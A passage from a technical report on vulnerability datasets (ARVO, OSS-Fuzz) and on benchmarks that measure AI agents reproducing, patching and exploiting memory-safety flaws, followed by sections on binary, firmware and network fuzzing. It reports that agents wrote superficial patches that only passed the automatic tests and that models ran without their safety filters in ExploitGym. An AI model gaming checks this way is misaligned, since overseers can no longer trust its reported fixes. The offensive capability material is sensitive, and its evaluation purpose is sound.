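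In other cases OSS-Fuzz had recorded the wrong fix. For a buffer overflow in the image library libheif, the recorded commit only edited the README file. The developers fixed the actual bug, a wrong size in a copy operation, nearly two years later. Until then, OSS-Fuzz listed the flaw as fixed while its crash input was available to attackers. In more than 300 further cases, the newest version of the software still crashed, and the team reported these cases to OSS-Fuzz.

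The 6,138 entries are 69% of the reports that passed this check. In a random sample of 100 reports, the team reproduced 81, so the full dataset could grow to about 7,200 entries. Mei and colleagues attribute most of the difference to computing time. LibreOffice, for example, takes several hours to compile, and finding a fix requires many builds, so large programs are probably underrepresented for now.

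The dataset has fewer separate flaws than entries, because two harnesses or two fuzzing engines can crash on the same mistake, and one code change can fix several crashes. After the team set aside 1,550 such duplicates, about 4,600 fixes remained. The ten projects with the most entries account for 36% of the dataset.

### Rebuilding old software

Old versions of a program often no longer compile because their build scripts download other software, which may have changed or moved to a new address. Google's own reproduction tool restores the main project to its state at the time of the bug, but not its dependencies. ARVO restores both, uses a container from the right period, and repairs broken download addresses. ARVO found only 53 missing downloads over eight years, and repairing one often helps reproduce many bugs.

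Mei and colleagues tried both tools on the 100 sampled reports. The table groups the reports by number of components, meaning separate code projects that the build combines.

| Components | Reports | Reproduced by Google's tool | Reproduced by ARVO's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 27 | 41 |
| 2–4 | 29 | 10 | 19 |
| 5–10 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| More than 10 | 14 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 37 | 81 |

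Of the three improvements, restoring the dependencies mattered most. Without it, ARVO's tool reproduced only 46 of the 81 vulnerabilities it otherwise reproduced, and without any of the three it reproduced 34. Each harness runs as a single program, even in the larger builds that Mei and colleagues call "multi-component", so ARVO doesn't contain systems of several programs that exchange messages.

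An older collection, OSS-Fuzz-OSV, has 3,381 vulnerabilities from 331 projects. It is part of the Open Source Vulnerabilities database, which users can search to find out whether their version of a program is affected. Google's system reproduces each bug shortly after its discovery and archives the result. This avoids many of the problems with outdated software, but Mei and colleagues argue that it favours bugs with few dependencies.

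The best evidence is that the 2,219 vulnerabilities in both ARVO and OSS-Fuzz-OSV have 0.83 dependencies on average, compared with 4.05 for ARVO as a whole. The 37% success rate of Google's tool is weaker evidence, because it measures how well the tool rebuilds bugs years later, whereas OSS-Fuzz-OSV keeps results from the time of discovery. A test built from OSS-Fuzz-OSV would probably include fewer programs like ImageMagick, which has 15 dependencies, even though fuzzing had found flaws in them.

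### Finding the fix

A test also needs the commit that fixed the bug, so that it can compare the program just before and just after the fix. OSS-Fuzz usually narrows the fix down to one day's commits. ARVO's tool then builds the commit in the middle of that range, runs the stored input, and repeats the process on the half in which the crash disappeared. Ten builds are enough for about 1,000 commits. For each build, the tool uses the dependency versions that were current at the time of the commit. If a commit doesn't compile, the tool tries a neighbouring one, and if too many fail, it tests the commits one by one.

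Mei and colleagues checked samples by hand and estimate that 89.4% of ARVO's fixes are correct, compared with 82.9% for OSS-Fuzz-OSV. They sampled vulnerabilities that appear in both collections. These have simpler builds than the rest of ARVO, so accuracy across the full dataset could be lower. Even at 89.4%, about 650 of ARVO's 6,138 entries would have the wrong fix.

Most of the errors come from changes that stopped the crash without removing the flaw. Suppose the invented image library overflows a buffer when a picture is wider than 10,000 pixels. To speed up fuzzing, a developer changes the harness to skip pictures wider than 5,000 pixels. The stored input no longer crashes the program, and ARVO's search correctly finds the commit that stopped the crash. But the library still has the flaw, and a dataset would present the harness change as its fix, which is a bad example for an AI system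 learning to write patches.

ARVO's tool also doesn't check that a crash has the same type and location as the one in the original report, so it may sometimes reproduce a different flaw with the same input.

The team's attempt to put old flaws back into newer code shows how one flaw can hide another. The team tried to restore 177 past vulnerabilities to a single version of the printing software GhostPDL and succeeded with 45. In 63 of the failures, a shallower flaw crashed the program before it reached the intended one. Something similar can happen during ordinary fuzzing, when developers have to fix an easy crash before the fuzzer can go further. A deep flaw may then enter the dataset late or not at all.

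Mei and colleagues also tried their method on syzbot, a service that continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel. They picked 144 reports at random, but 44 referred to code versions that aren't part of the kernel's main history. They reproduced 78 of the other 100, which is 54% of the original 144. Two didn't build, and 20 built but didn't crash, typically because the bugs were race conditions. Adding kernel reports would bring in a new kind of software, but the dataset would still consist of crashes that a fuzzer had found and researchers could reproduce.

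### How CyberGym selects its tasks

Wang and colleagues took 1,368 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks from ARVO and built the other 139 from newer OSS-Fuzz reports. They first filtered by commit message, the note in which a developer explains a change, because it is the source of the flaw description given to the AI system. GPT-4.1 rejected messages that didn't explain or locate the flaw, or that covered several fixes. Its instructions give "Fix illegal memory access" as an example of one that is too vague. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the accepted messages as descriptions with a median length of 24 words.

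Two of the researchers checked 300 of the model's decisions. Six of the 150 accepted messages lacked the detail needed to locate the flaw, and ten of the 150 rejected messages should have been accepted. The filter therefore works as intended, but it removes a lot of material. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a later test, applied a similar rule and lost about half of its candidates.

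The lost half is unlikely to resemble the half that remains. The filter favours projects whose developers write careful messages and fix one problem at a time, and flaws whose cause a developer could state in a sentence. For all other flaws, it lowers $P(K \mid E,R,T,D)$, the last factor in the formula for a flaw's chance of entering a dataset.

The second filter reruns the stored crash input on both versions of the program. The third removes tasks that share a fix, as well as programs with similar logic, which the team identified by comparing what the programs were doing when they crashed.

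The remaining tasks are spread very unevenly across 188 projects. GNU Binutils, a set of tools for compiled programs, has 103 tasks, and the document interpreter Ghostscript has 88. The camera-image decoder librawspeed has 46, while the web server nginx and the hardware emulator QEMU have one each. An average over all tasks therefore gives librawspeed 46 times the weight of nginx.

The sanitizers classed 882 of the crashes as faulty reads and 218 as faulty writes. Faulty writes tend to be more useful to an attacker because they change the program's memory. The median crash input is 259 bytes long, and the longest is exactly 1,048,576 bytes (1 MB). AFL limits inputs to the same size, so the fuzzers' settings probably determined the maximum.

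### Information levels and scores

CyberGym has four levels, each adding to the information in the one before. The last column shows how often an agent running GPT-4.1 succeeded.

| Level | What the agent receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Source code of the vulnerable version | 3.5% |
| 1 | Also a description of the flaw | 9.4% |
| 2 | Also the sequence of function calls that led to the crash | 13.1% |
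| 3 | Also the fix and the source code of the fixed version | 17.1% |

Level 1, the main test, resembles trying to reproduce a flaw from a public vulnerability notice. Level 3 resembles an attack on users who haven't yet installed a published fix.

Under CyberGym's current rule, an input fails if it also crashes the fixed version. In the first version of the study, from 2025, Wang and colleagues counted such crashes as successes too, but reported them separately. They dropped this rule in 2026. The agents had produced 759 crashes in fixed versions, 35 of which also occurred in the latest versions of the programs. From these 35, the team found nine new vulnerabilities.

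The best system in the 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the OpenHands scaffold, reproduced 11.9% of the flaws. In the 2026 version of the study, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 17.9%, and GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a random subset of 300 tasks. Anthropic reported 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview in its Project Glasswing announcement of April 2026. Later models may score higher, but the test has little room left to distinguish the strongest systems.

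Part of the increase may come from how the developers ran the tests. Wang and colleagues limited agents to 100 steps per task and found that GPT-5's score on the subset rose from 7.7% to 22.0% when they raised its reasoning effort from minimal to high. An AI company testing its own model can allow more steps and more reasoning.

The score also depends on which crash inputs the fuzzer produced. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 55.3% of tasks whose stored input was shorter than ten bytes. Among tasks with inputs of at least 100 bytes, which make up about two-thirds of the total, it solved between 9.5% and 14.5%, depending on the input's length. The same model would have scored much higher on a dataset with more short inputs.

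All the flaws are public, so the models may have seen them during training. Wang and colleagues compared four models' success rates on tasks from before and after each model's training cutoff, and found no significant differences. But each model had only 88 to 142 newer tasks, too few to rule out a moderate effect. GPT-4.1, for instance, solved 9.7% of the older tasks and 5.6% of the newer ones. The comparison also doesn't cover models released since then.

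Besides the restriction to memory errors, Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that fuzzing may find different flaws than people do by inspecting code, and that some real targets are available only as compiled programs.

### What the harness supplies

An agent starts a CyberGym task with much of what an attacker would need to find out. It has the source code, including the harness, and access to a running copy of the vulnerable program. The agent must produce a single file, which it submits with a short command. It then receives the program's output and can change the file and try again.

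| | In CyberGym | Against a product in use |
|---|---|---|
| Software and version | Given | The attacker has to find out |
| Entry point | One harness | Possibly many, including files, web forms, network services and updates |
| Form of the attack | One input file | A file, or several messages in the right order |
| Login or earlier session | None | Often necessary |
| Network connection to the target | None | Necessary for many attacks |
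| Source code | Given | Available only for some products |
| Feedback | Immediate, with a sanitizer's report | Often little or none |

For some attacks, this is reasonably realistic. An attacker who wants to send someone a malicious picture can download an open-source image viewer, read its code, and test pictures locally with AddressSanitizer. The finished attack may be a single file. But the attacker still has to find out whether the victim's viewer uses a vulnerable version of the library with the right image format enabled.

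A system's attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can send it data. Whoever wrote the harness has already chosen one of these places and written code that passes data to it, so a CyberGym score doesn't measure whether an AI system can find a product's attack surface. Even at level 0, where the agent has to find the flaw without a description, it gets the entry point.

The harness also limits which flaws an agent can get credit for finding. An agent that found a serious flaw in the invented image library's download function would score nothing, because the harness calls only `parse_image`.

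A harness can also make a task harder than a real attack. Some harnesses use the first few bytes of the input to choose settings and treat the rest as the file. The agent must then work out a format that no real program accepts. This is a small obstacle for an agent that can read the harness, but it is another way the test depends on how someone set up the fuzzing.

### Looking for new flaws through old harnesses

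Tests in which an AI system looks for unknown flaws avoid some of these problems because they don't require an existing bug report, description or fix. But if the tests use OSS-Fuzz harnesses, they are still limited to the projects and entry points those harnesses cover.

Wang and colleagues ran such a test on the latest versions of 431 OSS-Fuzz projects, which they built into 1,748 programs. GPT-4.1 crashed 16 of these programs and GPT-5 crashed 56. The team manually confirmed seven new vulnerabilities from GPT-4.1 and 22 from GPT-5. Both models found the same four vulnerabilities, so the total was 25.

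Carlini and colleagues describe a larger test of the same kind that Anthropic uses. Each model gets one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 OSS-Fuzz repositories. Anthropic grades the worst crash on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to full control over which instructions the program runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached the first step 150 to 175 times, the second about 100 times, and the third only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the first two steps and a handful at the third and fourth, and gained full control of ten programs.

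Years of fuzzing have removed many shallow flaws from these projects, so the low rates may understate how often a model would succeed on software that nobody has fuzzed. The rates may also overstate success, because the model gets a working program, a chosen entry point and clear feedback, which an attacker may not have. Neither test shows which effect is larger.

These tests measure how well an AI system can raise $P(T \mid E,R)$, the chance of triggering a flaw in enrolled and reachable code. Being good at finding neglected entry points would not improve the system's score.

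Wang and colleagues conclude that CyberGym is "a reliable proxy for agents' real-world cybersecurity capabilities" because GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 both at reproducing old flaws and at finding new ones. The comparison covers only two models, and both tests use OSS-Fuzz harnesses to look for memory errors. The matching results are good evidence that reproducing a flaw and discovering one through a harness require similar skills, but much weaker evidence of how agents perform on targets without a harness.

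### What CyberGym-E2E and ExploitGym add

Two tests from 2026 extend CyberGym to other stages of an attack or a repair. In Shi and colleagues' CyberGym-E2E, the agent has to find a flaw, trigger it and write a fix. In Wang, Schiller and colleagues' ExploitGym, the agent starts with a known crash and has to produce a working attack. The attack succeeds if it runs unauthorized code and thereby reads a secret file.

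| | CyberGym, level 1 | CyberGym-E2E | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,507 | 920 | 898 |
| Projects or programs | 188 OSS-Fuzz projects | 139 OSS-Fuzz projects | 161 OSS-Fuzz projects, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel |
| Help with the flaw | Description | None in the full test | Description and crash input |
| Required result | Crash input | Crash input and working fix | Attack that runs unauthorized code |
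| Main check | Sanitizer | Sanitizer and the project's own tests | Secret file, then a review of the method |

CyberGym-E2E puts the agent in an environment where it can build and edit the program, as a security engineer would. A fix counts as correct if it stops the crash the agent found and the project still passes its own tests. The table shows the results with a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per task. The "fix only" column is for an easier version in which the agent receives the crash input and a crash report.

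| Model | Fix only | Caused a crash | Crash and working fix | Also fixed the original flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |

All three models are good at fixing a flaw once they have a crash, so most of the difference between them comes from finding the crash. Cost also matters, since removing the $10 limit raised Opus 4.6's rate of working fixes from 37.9% to 62.6%, nearly as high as GPT-5.4's.

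The last column is much lower because agents often found and fixed a different flaw. About two-thirds of GPT-5.4's successes didn't stop the crash the task was based on. The programs are old versions, some with several flaws, and an agent needs only one of them to succeed. The 65.9% therefore partly reflects how many easy flaws the old code contained, and isn't the chance that GPT-5.4 would find a particular vulnerability.

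Some fixes were also superficial, because the agent added a check where the program crashed instead of correcting the mistake. Shi and colleagues still count such a fix as a success if it passes every automatic test, but they recommend that people review the agents' patches before using them.

CyberGym-E2E adds another selection step. An AI agent had to find and run the developers' own tests for the affected code, and an expert then checked them. In the first round, about 1,200 candidates reached this stage and 615 remained at the end. This step makes the automatic checks more trustworthy but favours projects with good tests. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their projects mainly process structured inputs, which may limit the variety of software.

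ExploitGym moves further from OSS-Fuzz. Of its 898 tasks, 520 come from OSS-Fuzz projects, 185 from V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 from the Linux kernel. The researchers removed the sanitizers, which would stop an attack at its first memory error, and, for the main test, turned off standard defences. The models had two hours per task and ran without the safety filters that usually block such requests.

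| Model | OSS-Fuzz projects (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total with defences off | Total with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |

For the last column, the team repeated only the tasks each model had already solved. One of the defences, address space layout randomization, places code and data at unpredictable memory locations, which makes it harder for an attacker to direct the program to a chosen instruction. The defences stopped most but not all of the attacks.

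A task counts as solved only if the attack uses the flaw in question. Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 tasks but used a different route in 69, which leaves 157 solved. AI judges decided which flaw each attack had used. For the Mythos Preview runs, the only judge was Claude, another Anthropic model. In a check against human reviewers, Claude agreed with them in 56 of 58 cases and was too lenient in the other two, so the figure of 157 may be slightly too high.

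Success on the OSS-Fuzz tasks still falls short of an attack on a product. The agent attacks the small program around the harness. A product that uses the same library, such as a photo editor, has a different memory layout, so an attacker would have to adapt the method to it. The OSS-Fuzz tasks also give the agent the entry point, as the V8 and kernel tasks do.

ExploitGym's OSS-Fuzz tasks include some flaws that people found without fuzzing, such as by reading the code. The reports for these flaws had no crash input, so ExploitGym used Claude Opus 4.6 to write one and kept the flaw only if the input triggered it through one of the chosen entry points. As a result, even flaws found without fuzzing had to be reachable through a harness. They also had to be flaws that Opus 4.6 could trigger, which probably makes this part of the test easier for AI systems than a random selection would be.

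The V8 tasks allow a more direct comparison because they include both flaws that ClusterFuzz found and flaws that people reported. Wang, Schiller and colleagues found that AI systems turned the human-reported flaws into working attacks more often. They think this is because people tend to report more serious flaws, while many fuzzer crashes are shallow or hard to exploit. If the same is true of other software, a test made only of fuzzer crashes would understate how often an AI system can exploit the flaws that people report.

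## Proprietary software and firmware

CyberGym, CyberGym-E2E and ExploitGym take all their tasks from software with public source code. Windows is proprietary, and so is most firmware, the software built into devices such as routers, cameras and cars. A dataset made from OSS-Fuzz reports can include flaws in the open-source libraries that such products use, but not flaws in the manufacturer's own code.

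### Why closed products are missing

To turn a bug into an ARVO entry, Mei and colleagues needed the old source code, a compiler that could add a sanitizer, a stored crash input and the commit with the fix. Outsiders usually have none of these for a closed product. They have the compiled program and perhaps a short notice that an update fixes a flaw.

Crash inputs are scarce for all kinds of software. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 470,921 public proofs of concept and related reports from 13 platforms but found none for 78.9% of CVEs. The existing reports typically lacked about 30% of the information needed to understand and reproduce the flaw. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) says CyberGym is unusually large because OSS-Fuzz had already produced the inputs.

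Licences can prevent researchers from sharing the vulnerabilities they manage to reproduce. Mei and colleagues distribute ARVO as more than 12,000 ready-built images that anyone can download and run. Commercial licences generally forbid publishing copies of a product, so a similar collection of old commercial programs would need each vendor's permission.

### How vendors fuzz their own products

A vendor has the source code, so it can do everything OSS-Fuzz does. Microsoft developed OneFuzz, a service that can fuzz Windows and Linux software whenever the code changes. Developers can add their own fuzz targets without help from a security team. A separate group reviews Windows features and uses fuzzing alongside design reviews and code analysis. Microsoft (2020) released OneFuzz under an open-source licence, which made the tool public but not the crashes it finds in Microsoft's products.

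Outsiders learn more from security updates. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) lists 16 Windows flaws that its researchers found with MDASH, an AI system that searches source code, and gives each flaw's component, CVE number, severity and type of attack, along with a brief description.

The article explains two of the flaws in detail. One is in the service that negotiates keys for encrypted network connections. The service copied a data structure that contained a pointer, so two parts of the program later released the same memory. An attacker could trigger this with two network packets. Microsoft withholds further details of how to exploit the flaw and appears to use placeholder names, such as `ike_A.c`, for the six source files involved. To make a CyberGym-style task from this flaw, a researcher would have to reconstruct the packets and obtain a vulnerable version of Windows.

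The other flaw, a use-after-free in the Windows network code, causes harm only if another part of the system reclaims the memory at the wrong moment. ARVO might have excluded this flaw even if Windows were open source, because it keeps only crashes that researchers can reproduce.

Microsoft also tested MDASH on private sets of 28 past flaws in the driver `clfs.sys`, seven in `tcpip.sys`, and 21 that it had planted in a sample driver. Microsoft has never published the sample driver, so it is unlikely to be in AI models' training data. This is an advantage over CyberGym's public bugs, but outsiders can't repeat Microsoft's test.

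### Fuzzing a program without its source code

Outsiders can still fuzz a binary, but they have to replace the coverage counters and sanitizers that a compiler would normally add. Dynamic instrumentation adds the counters while the program runs, for example inside an emulator, which imitates another computer's processor. *PeAR* (Charles, Oslington and colleagues, 2026) cites slowdowns of 10 to 100 times for this approach. At those speeds, a 24-hour run tests only as many inputs as a run without the slowdown would test in 14 minutes to 2.4 hours.

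Static instrumentation rewrites the binary before it runs. This is faster, but the tool has to distinguish instructions from data, and a mistake can break the program. PeAR, a static instrumentation tool, treated data tables in curl as code until its developers corrected it by hand.

Charles and colleagues compared PeAR with four other rewriting tools on 25 programs from FuzzBench, a standard set for testing fuzzers. They measured coverage on 20 of the programs, running each fuzzer ten times on each program for 24 hours per run. The experiment took about 4.25 years of processor time. The table gives coverage as a percentage of what the fuzzer AFL++ achieved with compiler instrumentation, counting a program as zero if the tool couldn't instrument it.

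| Tool | Programs instrumented, out of 25 | Average relative coverage |
|---|---|---|
| PeAR | 22 | 87.9% |
| ZAFL | 23 | 85.2% |
| StochFuzz | 22 | 79.2% |
| afl-dyninst | 15 | 57.8% |
| E9AFL | 2 | 6.6% |
| AFL++ with the emulator QEMU | Not compared | 87.8% |

The coverage comparison slightly favours PeAR, because it excludes the three programs that PeAR failed to instrument. The averages also hide large differences between programs. PeAR reached at least 92% relative coverage on 17 of the 20, but only 71% on FreeType, 33% on Little-CMS and 1% on libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic. Every other binary-only fuzzer that could run libpcap also reached 1%.

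Speed affected coverage less than one might expect from the slowdown figures. Charles and colleagues made PeAR about four times faster by reusing one process for many inputs and passing the inputs through memory, but average relative coverage rose by only two percentage points, to about 90%.

A closed product would be harder to test than the programs in the PeAR experiments, which are all open source and already have harnesses. The tester would first have to find a suitable function in the machine code and work out what arguments it expects. PeAR can then run the function in a loop and pass it the fuzzer's data as an argument. Most commercial Windows software comes only as binaries, according to *spotFuzzer* (2022), but the experiments covered only Linux, and PeAR's Windows version is still experimental.

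Weaker bug detection may matter more than slower fuzzing. PeAR can't yet add sanitizers, and *MallocSan* (2026) explains that compiler-based sanitizers can't fully protect existing binaries. Craaijo (2020), in *IdSan*, found only a handful of sanitizers that work without source code, and most of these miss overflows of global and stack variables. Craaijo's own sanitizer can detect them, but it needs either manual annotations or debugging information, which vendors often remove from finished products. A fuzzer may therefore trigger a flaw in a binary without anyone noticing.

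### Why firmware depends on its hardware

Firmware is usually closed source too, and it often can't run without the device it was written for. *What You Corrupt Is Not What You Crash* (Muench, Stijohann and colleagues) divides embedded devices into those with a general-purpose operating system such as Linux, those with a smaller specialised system, and those with none. In devices without an operating system, the application and the code that controls the hardware form a single program, called monolithic firmware.

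*FirmReBugger* (Duong, Chesser and colleagues, 2026) describes how monolithic firmware communicates with hardware. The firmware reads and writes registers, which are memory addresses connected to components such as sensors. A component can send an interrupt, which makes the processor pause its current work and run a particular function. With direct memory access (DMA), a component's data goes into memory without passing through the processor.

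The firmware of an invented weather station might read the temperature like this:

```c
while ((SENSOR->status & READY) == 0) { }
temperature = SENSOR->data;
```

The first line waits until a register shows that a sensor measurement is ready. If a tester runs the code in an emulator that always returns zero for this register, the program waits forever and never reaches the code that processes measurements. Other chips may use different registers, so an emulator written for one device may not work for another.

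Testers have several ways round this problem, each with its own drawback.

| Method | What the tester needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzz the device itself | Device | Slow restarts and few signs of a fault |
| Recompile the code for an ordinary computer | Source code and compiler | Flaws may appear or disappear |
| Emulate the processor but use the real components | Firmware and device | Slow communication with the device |
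| Emulate the processor and all components | Firmware and hardware documentation | A lot of work for each type of device |
| Let the fuzzer play the part of the components | Firmware | Crashes that can't happen on the device |

Restarting a physical device can take several minutes, and running tests in parallel requires more devices. Muench and colleagues cite researchers who had to move their tests to a simulator because fuzzing made their payment cards unusable. Another team fuzzed messages on a car's internal network and found some that unlocked all the doors, turned off the lights or kept the horn sounding. These effects were obvious to a person at the car, but a sanitizer wouldn't have reported them.

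Recent research has focused on the last method in the table, in which the emulator returns a value chosen by the fuzzer whenever the firmware reads a register. Some tools also analyse how the code uses each register. The weather station's code checks only one bit of the status register, so such a tool needs to try only two values there and can concentrate on varying the temperature.

The fuzzer can also choose values that real hardware would never send. Duong and colleagues describe a USB component that limits the size of each packet to fit the firmware's buffer. An emulator without this limit lets the fuzzer report a larger packet size, which makes the firmware overflow the buffer. The crash would be impossible on the real device, although the same code might be vulnerable on different hardware.

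### Memory faults without a visible crash

In 2018, Muench and colleagues tested whether memory errors are as easy to notice on embedded devices as on ordinary computers. They added five faults to both the XML parser expat and the encryption library Mbed TLS, which are open source: a stack overflow, a heap overflow, a double free, a null-pointer write and a misuse of the `printf` function. They triggered each fault on four systems, and the table counts the ten results for each system.

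| System | Immediate crash or reboot | Hang or later crash | Wrong results | No visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small computer with desktop Linux | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Router with embedded Linux | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera with a smaller operating system | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Development board without an operating system | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Part of the difference comes from the memory management unit, hardware that stops a program from using memory it doesn't own. The Linux systems have one, so a write to address zero crashes the program. On the development board, the same write succeeds and the program keeps running, because nothing it needs is stored there. On the camera, the write damages the operating system's memory, and the device reboots after a few seconds. Desktop Linux also checks the heap for damage sooner than the router does, which explains the router's later crashes.

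A fuzzer connected to a device usually looks for faults with a "liveness check", which sends a request and waits for a normal response. Muench and colleagues ran 100 one-hour sessions fuzzing expat on firmware without an operating system, and this check detected only a stack overflow and a `printf` fault.

They then added checks to the emulator that work much like a sanitizer and together caught all five faults. At realistic crash rates, the fully emulated firmware was also faster than the real device, even with the checks slowing it down. When the emulator had to pass hardware requests to the real device, fuzzing was more than ten times slower.

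The experiment used one device of each type and faults that were deliberately easy to trigger, so its percentages may not apply to other products. *Discovery and Identification of Memory Corruption Vulnerabilities on Bare metal Embedded Devices* criticises some of the checks for depending on information that is hard to recover from a binary, such as the position and size of each stack variable. But the experiment shows that a lack of crashes is weak evidence that a device is safe. The detection step in the formula for a flaw's chance of entering a dataset can fail even for the memory errors that OSS-Fuzz records well.

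### A test of nine firmware fuzzers

Duong and colleagues compared nine recent fuzzers for monolithic firmware. They used 61 firmware files based on 33 programs with 187 distinct bugs, and ran each fuzzer ten times for 24 hours on each file it could handle. This took about ten years of processor time.

Earlier researchers had often simplified firmware before fuzzing it, for example by shortening delays or removing communication with a complicated component. Duong and colleagues therefore tested some programs with and without these changes. The table shows how many bugs at least one fuzzer triggered.

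| Firmware | Bugs | Triggered |
|---|---|---|
| With the main obstacles removed | 174 | 127 (73%) |
| With the obstacles left in | 117 | 50 (43%) |
| Separate test of DMA | 4 | 4 (100%) |

The first two rows cover different selections of programs, so the obstacles may not account for the whole drop from 73% to 43%. Results for individual bugs are clearer. Most fuzzers consistently triggered one bug in a radio program when the firmware could read the radio's data directly. With the original communication code restored, only one fuzzer triggered it, in one of ten runs. No fuzzer triggered a particular bug in the Betaflight firmware, which contained all the obstacles.

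Duong and colleagues ranked the fuzzers by bug count instead of coverage, because coverage can be misleading for firmware. In one program, a bug let the fuzzer corrupt an address that determined which code ran next, so execution jumped to code it couldn't otherwise reach. After they fixed the bug, coverage fell by more than 35%. The bug counts are also imperfect because they include some crashes that couldn't happen on a real device.

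The collection also has a selection bias similar to ARVO's. Thirty of its 33 programs come from earlier papers on firmware fuzzing, and each had to contain a confirmed bug. A fuzzer had therefore already found many of the bugs, which probably raises the success rates. Duong and colleagues also left out bugs that fuzzers could trigger within an hour, which lowers the rates. The 43% therefore isn't an estimate of the share of all firmware flaws that fuzzers can find.

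### How far embedded libraries narrow the gap

Expat and Mbed TLS are enrolled in OSS-Fuzz, and Muench and colleagues note that many embedded devices use both. Bugs found in such libraries can therefore represent some of the bugs in a device's firmware, especially if the manufacturer still ships an old version of the library.

However, a version number isn't enough to tell whether a device is vulnerable. The manufacturer may have added a security fix without updating the number, or changed the library in a way that introduced a new flaw. *One Bad Apple Spoils the Barrel* (2022), a study of third-party components in firmware, found that vendors customise even standard file systems. A crash input from OSS-Fuzz might therefore need changes before it works on a device, or might not work at all.

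Missing memory protections make a fault harder for a tester to notice but can make it easier for an attacker to exploit. In the ExploitGym test, AI systems completed far fewer attacks with standard defences switched on. The results with defences off may be a better guide to devices that lack them, although an attack would still have to fit the device's processor and memory layout.

Many devices also don't run the kind of software that OSS-Fuzz tests. In *One Bad Apple Spoils the Barrel*, 63.8% of 34,136 firmware images weren't based on Linux. About two-thirds of the images came from one private source of smart-home firmware, so the share could be quite different for other devices. Firmware without Linux can still include small libraries such as Mbed TLS, but it relies on other code for much of what Linux normally does.

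Some of that code is open source and would suit ordinary fuzzing. The chip maker Analog Devices (2026) gives the example of Zephyr, an operating system for small devices. Zephyr's network code did not check the size of certain packets, which led to an integer underflow and incorrect buffer limits (CVE-2021-3323). The bug resembles the parser bugs that OSS-Fuzz often finds, and a harness might reach it without emulating a whole device.

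Libraries are much less useful for studying flaws in how a manufacturer controls access. Muench and colleagues observe that many known flaws in embedded devices involve authentication or insecure management interfaces. Such flaws are often specific to the product, like the invented router's login flaw.

### Datasets of closed-source and firmware flaws

Researchers have collected many firmware images, but an image alone doesn't show where its flaws are or how to trigger them. *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996* (2022) gathered over 18,000 images from the websites of 38 vendors. Collections like this favour manufacturers that offer public downloads. *AutoFirm* (2024) studied libraries in firmware for internet-connected devices, and its researchers knew of no public dataset, so they collected the images themselves.

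The table compares these collections with sets of known flaws.

| Collection | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Duong and colleagues | Firmware with known bugs, publicly available | 187 bugs in 33 programs |
| Microsoft, past cases | Flaws in two Windows drivers, private | 35 flaws |
| Microsoft, sample driver | Planted flaws, private | 21 flaws |
| *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996* | Firmware images from public downloads | Over 18,000 images |
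| *One Bad Apple Spoils the Barrel* | Firmware images, public and private | 34,136 images, 11,086 of them public |

The sets of known flaws are all much smaller than ARVO, which has 6,138 entries. Newer firmware tests also differ in what they require. *Cross-Corpus Evaluation of Generalizable Vulnerability Detection in IoT Firmware* (Rumman and Islam, 2026) introduces IoTVulBench, a set of human-checked examples for testing whether a system can recognise vulnerable firmware code. In *ReproBench* (2026), an AI agent must reproduce a flaw in real firmware given only its CVE number, so it has to do much of the work that OSS-Fuzz has already done for CyberGym.

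*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tests whether AI systems can find vulnerabilities in closed-source software. It uses 12 components that come with Windows, each containing between 1,097 and 34,984 functions. An AI system can attack them through files, disk images, requests from local programs or network traffic, and the test replays its crash input on a fresh virtual machine. A related dataset, WINDIFFER, contains fixes for past flaws in 11 of the 12 components.

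This approach still selects for software that is easy to test, even though it needs neither an OSS-Fuzz harness nor Microsoft's source code. Every component has to work with default settings and without special hardware, which excludes drivers for particular devices. Firmware for unusual chips would be even harder to include, since testers can't set up a fresh copy of the device as easily as a fresh copy of Windows.

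## Network daemons, configuration errors and multi-component systems

The Windows test runs each crash input on a fresh virtual machine, so earlier attempts can't affect the result. OSS-Fuzz mostly tests functions that take one array of bytes and return, which makes it easy to start fresh. But the response of a network daemon, a program that runs in the background and answers requests from other computers, may depend on what it received a minute ago, who has logged in and what its other processes are doing. Some systems are unsafe because of their settings or how several programs work together, even though none of their functions is faulty.

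### Why a server doesn't fit into one function call

*AFLNet Five Years Later* (Meng, Pham and colleagues, 2024) uses a small file server called LightFTP as an example. A client sends it seven messages: a user name, a password, and commands to create a folder, open it, upload a file, list the folder's contents and log out. LightFTP creates the folder only if the user name and password were correct.

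A harness could put the whole session into one array, which the fuzzer would then alter as it would a file. But almost any change to the first two messages breaks the login. If the fuzzer makes five random changes, each equally likely to fall in any of the seven messages, both login messages stay intact only 19% of the time ((5/7)⁵). In most runs, the server would reject the later commands before reaching the code that handles them.

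Fuzzers such as AFL are also designed for programs that start quickly, run as a single process, and exit once they have read their input. Schumilo, Aschermann and colleagues (2021) point out in *Nyx-Net* that most network services start slowly, keep running between connections, and often create more processes or threads. Background threads can also execute code unrelated to the current input, so the fuzzer saves useless inputs that appear to have reached new code.

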